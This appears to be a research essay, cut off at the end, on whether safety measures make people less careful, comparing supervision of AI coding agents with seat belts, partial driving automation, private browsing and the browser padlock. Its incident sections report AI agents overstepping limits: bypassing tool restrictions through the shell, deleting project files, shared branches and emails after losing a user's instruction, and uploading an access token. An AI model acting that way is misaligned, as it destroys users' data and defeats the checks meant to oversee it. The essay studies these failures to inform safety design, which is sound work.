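At some point, 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions begin with the checks bypassed. The second figure is a share of sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. These users turned off a protection that was on by default, so although they may be taking too much risk, the reason can't be that they trust the prompts too much.

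### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval more often as they gain experience, from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

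Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible and counts against the idea that experienced users have simply stopped paying attention. But part of the rise in interruptions is almost automatic, because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer object by rejecting a command before it runs and have to interrupt instead. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction.

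Users may interrupt an agent for reasons other than preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. None of the common reasons was specifically to stop a dangerous action, although some corrections may have done that. A user could get better at steering the agent without getting better at spotting a command that deletes a home directory.

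The people with 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day. These users may already have wanted a more independent agent when they started. Following the same people over time would show how much each person changed.

Data from Anthropic's own staff are more encouraging. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in their Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users whose trust is calibrated should intervene less as a tool improves. But these figures don't measure whether the agent avoided rare damage while doing the tasks.

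Among outside customers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical. They may also have more places where something can go wrong, so there can be the least supervision where mistakes are hardest to spot.

How long people leave an agent alone is a rough sign of how much they delegate. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, before shortening somewhat. Permission prompts were still the default then, so an automated reviewer can't have caused the increase.

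Anthropic reports that business users of its automated reviewer submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). This figure comes closer to measuring how much a protection itself increases delegation. If dangerous events rose in the same proportion, k in the break-even formula would be 1.25, well below the break-even points of 7.8 for people like Anthropic's testers and 3.6 for someone who used to catch 60% of dangerous commands.

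This is reassuring, but not conclusive. Developers who chose the reviewer may have been more productive already, in which case the reviewer caused less than a 25% increase. But the number of pull requests doesn't measure changes in the kind of work people delegate. A developer who submits as many as before but now lets the agent work on the live database is taking more risk, and this figure would not show it.

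### Harm with prompts and with an automated reviewer

Anthropic has also compared harm in real sessions. Its researchers used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Severity was scored from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning something like deleting rows from a live database.

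Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison deserves attention because, unlike any of the experiments with AI agents, it covers real work and includes any effect the reviewer had on users' behaviour. If people relaxed or delegated more because of the reviewer, any resulting harm should show up in the 2.4%.

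But these are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often each kind of session is flagged. Suppose there are equal numbers of manual sessions and sessions with the reviewer. The safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 with the reviewer, and 63 of the flagged sessions in each group contain serious harm. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, so the reviewer would appear to have cut serious harm by more than half when it had made no difference. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, and a safety system could easily treat the two modes differently, for instance by flagging sessions in which the reviewer had blocked something.

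Users also chose which mode to use, since the reviewer wasn't yet the default. Careful developers may have kept manual approval for their most sensitive work, as Anthropic recommended. Manual sessions would then contain more severe accidents simply because more was at stake. The opposite bias is also possible, because people may have used the reviewer for longer tasks, which give an agent more opportunities to cause harm in a single session.

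Some of the harmful commands in the manual-approval sessions could also have run without anyone seeing a prompt, because broad standing rules are so common. If so, the comparison is partly between a reviewer and no check at all. It would still be a fair comparison with prompts as people really use them, but not with prompts that people leave on.

The gap is also smaller than the experiment with testers would suggest. In that experiment, people let through 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as the automated reviewer did. In the flagged sessions, the rate of serious harm was only 2.6 times as high with manual approval as with the reviewer. If nothing else differed, people using the reviewer would have exposed themselves to about three times as much danger. But people may be more careful with their own files than the testers were, and any of the selection problems could also explain the difference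 between the two ratios, so the calculation is better treated as a reason to collect better data than as an estimate of k.

Anthropic could fix most of this by randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other and comparing serious harm across all their sessions, not just the flagged ones.

### Incident reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports on how AI agents can damage files. They classed only 158 as incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. Most of the reports came from GitHub, where programmers report faults in software.

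Failed user review was a contributing cause in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Six reports involved both problems. User review typically failed because nobody was reviewing the action, rather than because someone misread a prompt.

Zhong and colleagues think that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to disable safeguards. In one case they report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. When a sandbox blocks legitimate work, the tool keeps offering to run the failed command outside it, and some users eventually disable the sandbox altogether.

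Software was a bigger problem than users, though. Zhong and colleagues counted the model as a cause in 168 reports and the harness, the program that runs the agent's commands, in 218. In 77 reports, the agent got around a restriction on one of its tools by using the shell. In another 52, a filter checked the text of a command but didn't detect what the command did. A user who relied on either protection would have been overconfident, but the reports rarely show what users believed.

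The reports are also a poor guide to how often harm goes unnoticed. Where the information was available, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately. That share is almost certainly too high for agents in general, because people can't report damage they haven't discovered. The 8% of cases in which the affected user never noticed came from security researchers. Even when people did notice the harm, they often couldn't undo it, and 40% of cases with a known outcome involved a permanent loss.

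Companies' own logs can include mistakes that customers would never report publicly. Anthropic describes two cases from its internal log. In one, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project), and the agent deleted branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In the other, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both mistakes came from attempts to be helpful, which makes this kind of mistake hard to anticipate.

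In 56 of the public reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes the model still had the instruction, but in 28 cases the instruction had disappeared. A model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter version. This process, called compaction, can remove a rule that the user assumes is still in force.

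Summer Yue, who led alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost emails this way in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she agreed. By her account, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. It began deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

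Yue had treated an instruction as if it were an enforced limit. If a mail account lets an agent read messages but not delete them, the agent can't delete them even if the model has lost its instructions. An instruction protects the inbox only while the model still has it and follows it. Yue later said that she had become overconfident because the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. That success was no evidence against this failure, because the test inbox was too small to trigger it.

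## Road safety: field studies and crash investigations

Anthropic's figures on serious harm cover only the sessions that its safety systems flagged, whereas road-safety researchers can count every death in a country.

### Seat belts and the people outside the car

Engineering studies from the 1970s implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without legally required safety devices. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, estimated that other effects had cancelled virtually all of that benefit. He attributed only part of the offset to riskier driving, because he also allowed for buyers who would have chosen safer cars anyway. He also estimated that the rules led to more non-fatal crashes. He described the behavioural evidence more cautiously, as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

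In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson argued that Peltzman had used unsuitable death rates and poor stand-ins for things he couldn't measure. When Robertson corrected these problems in the model and accounted for motorcycles, the results indicated that regulation had reduced deaths.

Seat belts allow a cleaner test because they can't protect anyone outside the car. If belted drivers take more risks, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) tracks belt use and road deaths in all 50 American states and Washington, D.C., from 1983 to 1997. Every state except New Hampshire began requiring belts, at different times between the mid-1980s and the end of the 1990s.

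Cohen and Einav found that higher belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths outside them. They compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use caused by the new laws, whose timing depended mostly on politics. They used this method because a simple comparison of states can mislead. States with higher belt use had more deaths outside cars per mile driven, which seems to support Peltzman, but they also had more deaths inside cars. Belts are unlikely to have caused those deaths, since they cut the risk of death in a crash by almost half. It is more likely that people buckle up where driving is dangerous.

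The data don't rule out some compensation. In the percentage version of the model, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is a rise of about 0.2% in deaths outside cars for a 1% rise in belt use. Roughly 5,000 people outside cars died each year, so that would mean up to about 10 more deaths a year. The best estimate for deaths inside cars, which numbered about 35,000 a year, is a fall of 0.13%, or about 47. Even at the upper end, then, the extra deaths outside cars would offset only about a fifth of the lives saved inside them, and the estimate of 47 already includes any deaths inside cars caused by riskier driving.

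One exception was that states with primary laws, which let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, had about 8% more deaths among people outside cars in one version of the model. Cohen and Einav doubted that riskier driving explained this, since belt use itself showed no such effect, but they had no other explanation.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original results and added data up to 2019. The unexplained increase was no longer statistically significant in the longer series. Some compensation remains possible, because when they gave populous states more weight, an upgrade to a primary law was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the model.

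The longer series also counts against Wilde's thermostat theory, which predicts that a safety measure's benefit will fade as people adjust. Deaths inside cars fell by about 5% in the year a primary law took effect and were about 9% lower after four or more years.

### Bicycle helmets

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether helmets make cyclists take more risks. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it.

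The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Most of the studies compared people who wear helmets with people who don't, and cautious people are more likely to wear them. Ten found that helmeted cyclists behaved more safely, for instance by drinking less before riding. A cautious person could take slightly more risk because of the helmet and still ride more carefully than someone without one.

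Only three studies measured the same cyclists without a helmet and then with one. Esmaeilikia and colleagues conclude that none of them supported risk compensation, but one, a Norwegian experiment, is open to dispute. In it, people who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without them, while people who didn't normally wear them rode at the same speed either way. The reviewers argue that slowing down without a helmet doesn't prove that people speed up when they start wearing one. That is logically correct, but regular users who had gradually become faster over years of riding with a helmet would probably show the same pattern, and giving a newcomer a helmet for one ride wouldn't reveal such a gradual change.

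The two supportive studies are weak evidence about cycling too. One measured the behaviour of motorists, specifically how closely they passed a cyclist wearing a helmet. In the other, people inflated a balloon on a computer screen. Evidence from outside the review is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a study in which cyclists who reported always wearing a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who reported not wearing one.

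### Brakes, tyres and painted lines

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. An analysis of German crashes predicted that they would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. In one of the few real experiments on the subject, researchers in Munich then randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes.

Drivers with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, and the total did not change. They seemed to take more risks on snow and ice than the brakes justified. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* counts this as partial compensation, because the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented. Taxi drivers may change their driving more than most people would, since a faster trip leaves time for another fare.

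American data are less clear. Kahane and Dang (2009) analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007 in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Anti-lock brakes reduced overall crashes by 6% in cars but had almost no net effect on fatal ones. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals fell by 13%, while fatal crashes in which a car left the road rose by 9%.

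Other figures make it doubtful that this was compensation, although it looks like it. Drivers with anti-lock brakes caused 37% fewer collisions with other vehicles on wet and icy roads, where they should have caused more if they were going too fast. The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was about 28% in the early 1990s but shrank after safety campaigns taught people to keep their foot on the brake, so some of the early harm may have come from using the brakes wrongly. Kahane and Dang had no convincing explanation for the rest. NHTSA also measured speeds at the roadside and found no significant difference between cars with and without anti-lock brakes, although those with them went very slightly faster.

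Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, did much better. NHTSA estimated early on that it cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars and 70% in light trucks and vans. Most drivers seldom feel it working, so they have little chance to adjust to it.

Compensation is easier to measure when a driver can use the protection to save time. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* describes an experiment in which drivers waited at a junction and chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Faster acceleration gave them an extra half-second of safety margin, but they used up about three-quarters of it by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. Swedish drivers with studded tyres also took a bend faster than those without, but not by enough to use up all the extra grip.

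Formula One drivers have much more to gain from taking risks than ordinary drivers do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that they drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, and estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

In the most worrying result, drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 marked crosswalks over five years and 31 at 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crosswalks, but the risk per pedestrian was still about twice as high. People may have felt safer at marked crosswalks and watched the traffic less, although cities may also choose to mark crossings that are already dangerous.

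### When people use up a protection

The road studies suggest that people rarely cancel the whole benefit of a protection. They are more likely to use up part of it when they notice the protection and gain something by relying on it:

| Protection | What people gain by relying on it | How much of the benefit they used up |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | a little time | little or none |
| Bicycle helmets | a little time | little or none in most studies |
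| Stability control | nothing they notice | no sign of any |
| Studded tyres | time | some |
| Faster acceleration | a shorter wait | about three-quarters |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | time and perhaps fares | all by number of crashes, part by harm |
| Safer Formula One cars, 1963–1973 | a better chance of winning | all by number of casualties |
| Painted crosswalks | an easier crossing | possibly more than all |

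The pattern fits most of these cases, but there are exceptions. Cyclists notice their helmets and could respond by riding faster, yet most studies found no sign that they do. The racing drivers responded especially strongly to changes that made a crash more survivable, though they couldn't feel those changes while driving. Knowing about a protection may therefore be enough to change behavior if the prize is large.

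Crosswalks fit least well, because pedestrians gain so little by relying on them, but they are the easiest case to explain with the break-even formula. A painted crosswalk can't stop a car, so its own catch rate is zero, and any loss of care makes people less safe. The same is true of a disclaimer under a chatbot's answer, which can't stop an error.

An automated reviewer is noticeable and saves time, so the pattern predicts that users will partly compensate for it, probably more than drivers do for seat belts. It is harder to say how much they will compensate, because the reviewer may also do more to prevent harm than anti-lock brakes do.

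### How drivers change over weeks with partial automation

Seat belts and brakes protect people who are still driving, whereas partial automation does much of the driving itself. It keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over, which is much closer to supervising an AI agent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab studied 20 volunteers who drove cars with different levels of automation for four weeks. At first, the automation made little difference to the drivers' attention. After a month, those driving a Volvo that steered itself within its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely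 to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

Only about half of the volunteers had the Volvo with lane-centring, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, presumably on easier stretches of road, which could explain some of the difference from manual driving. That choice doesn't easily explain why the same people became less attentive over the month. A short laboratory session could miss much of this decline.

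In a later IIHS study, 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot drove with it for a month. Over about 12,000 miles, they received almost 3,900 reminders to pay attention, or about one every three miles. Drivers stopped most reminders within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel, and they became better at responding before a reminder escalated. But as the weeks passed, they also looked away more, and more often did other things or had both hands off the wheel around the time of a reminder.

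Drivers responded to the reminders, but they learned how to satisfy the sensor, which measures force on the wheel and can't detect whether anyone is watching the road. Around half of the reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so drivers also had reason to regard them as a nuisance. Pressing a key to approve an AI tool's command is a similar response, because it doesn't show whether the user has read the command.

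Inattention matters less if partial automation prevents more crashes than it causes, but that benefit is hard to find. In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined crash records for Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. By contrast, automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is close, roughly halves rear-end crashes in IIHS studies. Drivers gain little day to day by relying on emergency braking, whereas partial automation frees their hands and eyes for other things whenever it is on.

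### Two crashes in March 2018

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator Uber employed to sit behind the wheel and take over in such a case was looking at her phone and looked up too late.

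The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity is weaker here because a camera inside the car recorded where she was looking.

The investigators also blamed Uber. A few months earlier, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings it had of them. It also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. Uber was therefore relying on one person to catch whatever its software missed.

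Five days later, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier at about 71 miles an hour. The driver, Walter Huang, died. The car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds, and the NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. It also faulted Tesla for monitoring drivers' attention by the force on the steering wheel, which it considered a poor measure. The impact was worse because the state hadn't repaired the barrier's damaged crash cushion.

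Huang had told his family that the car had veered towards that same barrier before, so he evidently knew roughly where the system could fail. A better explanation of Autopilot's limits might not have saved him, because a driver can know about a failure and still not watch for it on an ordinary morning commute.

In both cases, the automation made a mistake that a person could have seen, and the company's measures for keeping that person attentive were weak. The investigations show how these failures combined but, like other incident reports, not how common such failures are.

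### What drivers read into the name "Autopilot"

In 2019 the IIHS published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five partial-automation systems. The drivers were told the systems' names but not their makers. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most about a third for any other name. Of the five, only Cadillac's Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving, so people's guesses from the names were a poor guide to what the cars could do.

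Many people will have recognised "Autopilot" and remembered Tesla's publicity or videos of drivers asleep at the wheel. The survey can't separate the effect of the word from that reputation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, avoided this problem by inventing two names for one system, "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist". People who learned about AutonoDrive were more likely to overestimate it. But their briefing also emphasised what the system could do, while the DriveAssist briefing emphasised its limits, so the name may explain only part of the difference.

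California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla later added "Supervised" to the second name. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's decision that the marketing had broken state law. It could have suspended Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days, but first gave the company time to comply. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would not have its licence suspended.

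The case established that the marketing was misleading under California law, which didn't require proof that the name had caused a crash. No comparison of crash rates before and after a name change has settled whether the name contributes to crashes. Huang's case suggests that a name can matter less than months of smooth driving, at least for an experienced user. It may matter more to a beginner, who has little else to go on when judging what a system called "auto mode" will catch.

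### How far the comparison with AI tools goes

A driver using partial automation and a developer supervising an agent both watch a system that is nearly always right, and both would rather be doing something else. The road studies show that drivers' attention can decline within a month and that drivers learn to satisfy attention reminders without paying attention. Developers probably behave in much the same way.

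The largest difference between driving and supervising an agent is the time available to react. The events that led to Herzberg's death took less than six seconds, and a driver has to watch continuously because a mistake can come at any moment. A permission prompt halts the agent until the developer answers, so the developer can take ten minutes to read one command and can safely look away between prompts. This advantage disappears once an automated reviewer or a broad standing rule lets the agent act without stopping, because the agent can then delete a folder before the developer has time to react.

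Drivers also may die if they don't pay attention, yet they still look away. This suggests that developers, who risk only lost files and embarrassment, might do so even more. The Tempe operator is a closer match because she endangered someone else. Similarly, a developer's mistake on a live database would often harm customers.

Damage to files is easier to limit than damage from a road crash, because a developer with a working backup can restore deleted files. But some agent mistakes, such as sending private data to the wrong person, can't be undone.

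Exposure also differs, because a driver with better brakes can still drive only one car, while a developer can run several agents at once. So the finding that drivers rarely cancel the benefit of a protection may not apply to developers who delegate much more work.

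## Surveys and interviews: what users believe protects them

The survey about the name "Autopilot" could show that drivers were wrong because the researchers knew what each car could do. Users' beliefs about private browsing and the browser padlock can be checked in the same way, because what each one protects against is well known.

### What private browsing hides

Private browsing, which Chrome calls Incognito mode, mainly hides a user's browsing from others who use the same computer. When the user closes the private windows, the browser deletes the session's cookies and temporary files and keeps no browsing history. But websites, the internet provider and an employer that runs the network can normally still see what the user does.

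Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, asked 460 Americans to imagine a new browser, read an explanation of its private mode and predict what would happen in 20 situations. Participants usually answered once for ordinary browsing and once for private browsing. Many thought private browsing prevented things that it doesn't:

| What can happen in either mode | Thought ordinary browsing prevented it | Thought private browsing prevented it |
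|---|---|---|
| Google links the searches of a logged-in user | 1.5% | 56.3% |
| A website estimates the user's location | 5.2% | 40.2% |
| An employer tracks browsing on its network | 1.1% | 37.0% |
| A website sees the user's IP address | 0.7% | 25.2% |
| The government tracks browsing | 4.1% | 22.6% |
| The internet provider tracks browsing | 3.0% | 22.0% |

Nearly everyone knew that an employer could track ordinary browsing, so general ignorance of the internet can't explain these answers. But more than a third were overconfident about what private mode covers and thought it would stop this tracking. In addition, 27.1% thought private mode gave better protection against viruses, which one participant called "a no brainer really, when in private mode nothing is stored".

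People understood much better what private mode does on their own computer, and only 5.2% were wrong about whether the browser's menu would keep a history. People seem to have assumed that this real protection also applied to other computers. Of those who were wrong about Google searches, 144 explained that private mode doesn't save search history, which is true of the browser but not of Google. Miranda Wei, one of the researchers, told the University of Chicago that private mode made more sense when people shared computers.

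Participants also underestimated some of private mode's protections. About half wrongly expected a downloaded file to appear in the browser's list of downloads, and 30% thought Google would link searches by someone who wasn't logged in.

Reading the browser's own explanation hardly helped. Each participant saw one of 13 texts, 12 from real browsers and one deliberately vague control. On the 14 questions with a clear answer, people who read the vague text got 10.4 right on average. Only two texts did significantly better, with averages of 11.1 and 11.3. Both came from Chrome's desktop version and said that websites, employers and internet providers might still see the user's activity. With 12 comparisons, one or two such results could be chance, although the similarity of the two Chrome texts makes that less likely.

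The researchers told participants to read the text and let them reopen it, so people who skip it at home may understand even less. Participants who used private mode more often were no more accurate. Even Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once recommended incognito mode to people who didn't want federal and state authorities to track them.

A wrong belief does harm only if people act on it. In *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode*, a study of 20 people, some participants had sent unencrypted emails in private mode because they thought it kept the emails confidential. Most of those who used the mode did so while logged in to a personal account, usually with Google, and thought the company would lose its record of their browsing when they closed the window.

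### What the padlock meant

For decades, browsers showed a padlock beside a web address when the connection was encrypted. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering what passes between the user and the site. The padlock didn't mean that the site was legitimate, because a criminal can encrypt the connection to a fake bank site.

For *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the padlock meant. Only 11% chose a secure connection and no other meaning. Google cited that figure when it decided to drop the icon from Chrome, according to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

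The other 89% were not necessarily all badly mistaken. Respondents could choose several meanings, and the 89% includes anyone who chose both "the connection to the website is secure" and "the website is secure", which is vague enough to mean much the same thing. There is clearer evidence of misunderstanding in the 30% who didn't choose a secure connection at all and the 51% who thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site, which is the belief a phishing site exploits. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ describes a separate study in which some people thought the padlock meant a site was trustworthy or genuine.

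The Google survey also included an experiment. Before asking about the padlock, the researchers showed everyone a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop and randomly varied the icon beside its address. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably go ahead with their order, compared with 53% with a neutral icon and 50% with no icon. Some of this caution may have been sensible, because a missing padlock used to mean that the connection wasn't encrypted. But some respondents clearly thought the padlock meant more than encryption, including one who wrote that it "builds trust with the customers".

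Among people who mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. This suggests that the misunderstanding itself increases trust. However, the reported significance test covers 566 people, about twice as many as mentioned the padlock, so it is unclear which groups it compares.

People's actions also differ from what they say about the padlock. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite a simulated banking study by Schechter and colleagues in which every participant entered a password even though the padlock was missing. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspect that people think about the icon less in real life than the respondents to their own survey did. A missing padlock may therefore deter fewer people than the survey implies. The paper also cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which more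 people fell for phishing when the browser showed signs of encryption, so a visible padlock can still help criminals.

### What developers think an agent can reach

It is harder to find out whether people are wrong about an AI agent, because what the agent can reach depends on the tool, the settings and the computer. Salerno and colleagues asked developers about their understanding but didn't inspect their computers, so their results show how confident developers are but not how often that confidence is misplaced.

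Of the 115 survey respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agent behaved, but almost half of the 18 interviewees said they understood it only partly or not at all. Perhaps answering questions for half an hour made the interviewees notice gaps in their understanding that they would have missed when ticking a box.

Most survey respondents (62.6%) said they had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. At least 41 people must therefore have both claimed full understanding and reported such doubts. The two answers can be compatible, since knowing how agents work may be a reason to distrust them. But several interviewees who said they understood agents meant only that they could follow the agent's output. One said he understood "only observable things".

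Users learn little about what an agent can access by reviewing its output. About 74% of respondents reviewed the agent's changes by hand, but only 26% watched which files it read. If an agent reads a password file without changing it, a review of its changes won't reveal that. One developer interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project, and found that it had changed others too. The agent had stayed within its permissions, which covered more than the developer had in mind.

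Almost 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it administrator access. But people can refuse only if the agent has to ask, and in Anthropic's records nearly half of Claude Code users had broad standing rules that let it act without asking. Some of these users would presumably also say they would never share sensitive data, but nobody has measured how many, because the survey and the records cover different people.

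### When developers stop reading, and what they rely on instead

Just under half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third skimmed them and a fifth approved them by default, though people could choose more than one answer. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything."

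Most developers said they save their attention for requests that seem important. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is close to the policy that follows from Herley's calculation, but it fails when a dangerous request looks harmless, as commands like `python3 setup.py` do.

Developers also relied on other protections. About 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55% when safeguards limited risky actions. Three interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent worked in such an environment. This is risk compensation, and it may well have been reasonable. Salerno and colleagues don't report what each person's sandbox blocked, so we can't tell who judged its protection correctly.

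Trust in the company or tool mattered about as much as safeguards did. Because of that trust, 57% of respondents were more willing to grant permission. A good record is some evidence that an agent rarely makes mistakes, but it can't stop a bad command the way a sandbox can. One interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims".

The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, and these volunteers may have stronger opinions about agents than most developers. The survey also skipped the permission questions for eight people who said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so the figures on reading permission requests come from the remaining 107. Some of the eight may have used tools that don't ask, but others may have been the least attentive people in the sample.

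### Confidence in AI and checking its work

Trusting an AI system's answers is different from trusting a safety setting, but both can lead people to check less. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one. The researchers first gave them examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or verifying code.

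Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the tasks. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own.

This looks like complacency, but sensible people would also check less if they trusted AI mainly with tasks it does well. Microsoft Research, where most of the paper's authors work, says the survey suggests that people review output less when they think little is at stake and more when the stakes are high. Lee and colleagues didn't grade the AI's work, so they can't say whether more checking would have found errors. It could also be that frequent checking lowers people's confidence in AI, rather than confidence leading them to check less.

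Some participants gave reasons for not thinking critically that had little to do with trust. They lacked time or didn't know the subject well enough to improve the answer. Telling them that the AI can be wrong wouldn't give them more time or knowledge.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, did grade the answers. Their team, led from Aalto University in Finland, gave people 20 logic problems of the kind used in American law-school admissions. In the first of two studies, 246 people worked with ChatGPT, scored 13.0 on average and thought they had scored 16.5. The second study added a group without AI and promised everyone a small bonus for estimating their score accurately:

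| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

HIIT's press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* attributes overconfidence to AI but doesn't mention that people without AI overestimated themselves just as much. In the first study, AI users seemed more biased than unaided people from older research, but the difference was no longer clear once the researchers recruited their own comparison group. That comparison is also imperfect, because they excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only five of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

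The two groups may still have been wrong for different reasons. After the first study, participants thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 problems on its own, when it averaged 13.65. The AI users therefore overrated the tool as well as themselves, while people working alone could overrate only themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests one reason people find it hard to judge their own performance with AI. A novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so the quality of the work is no longer a good guide to how much the novice understands.

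Participants were a poor check on ChatGPT. In the second study, they scored slightly lower than ChatGPT did alone. They were 86% confident in their correct answers and 83% confident in their wrong ones, so their confidence barely helped them decide which answers to recheck.

Both studies used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model would probably solve nearly all of these problems, so an estimate of 17 might be too low. The overconfidence would then disappear even though no one had become better at judging the tool.

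According to HIIT, "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The second study found a weak link. The correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was 0.20, so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Participants also rated their own understanding, and those who overestimated their performance may have overrated their understanding too. The result is still a reason to doubt that technical knowledge alone makes people better judges of their work with AI.

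### Saying one is careful and being careful

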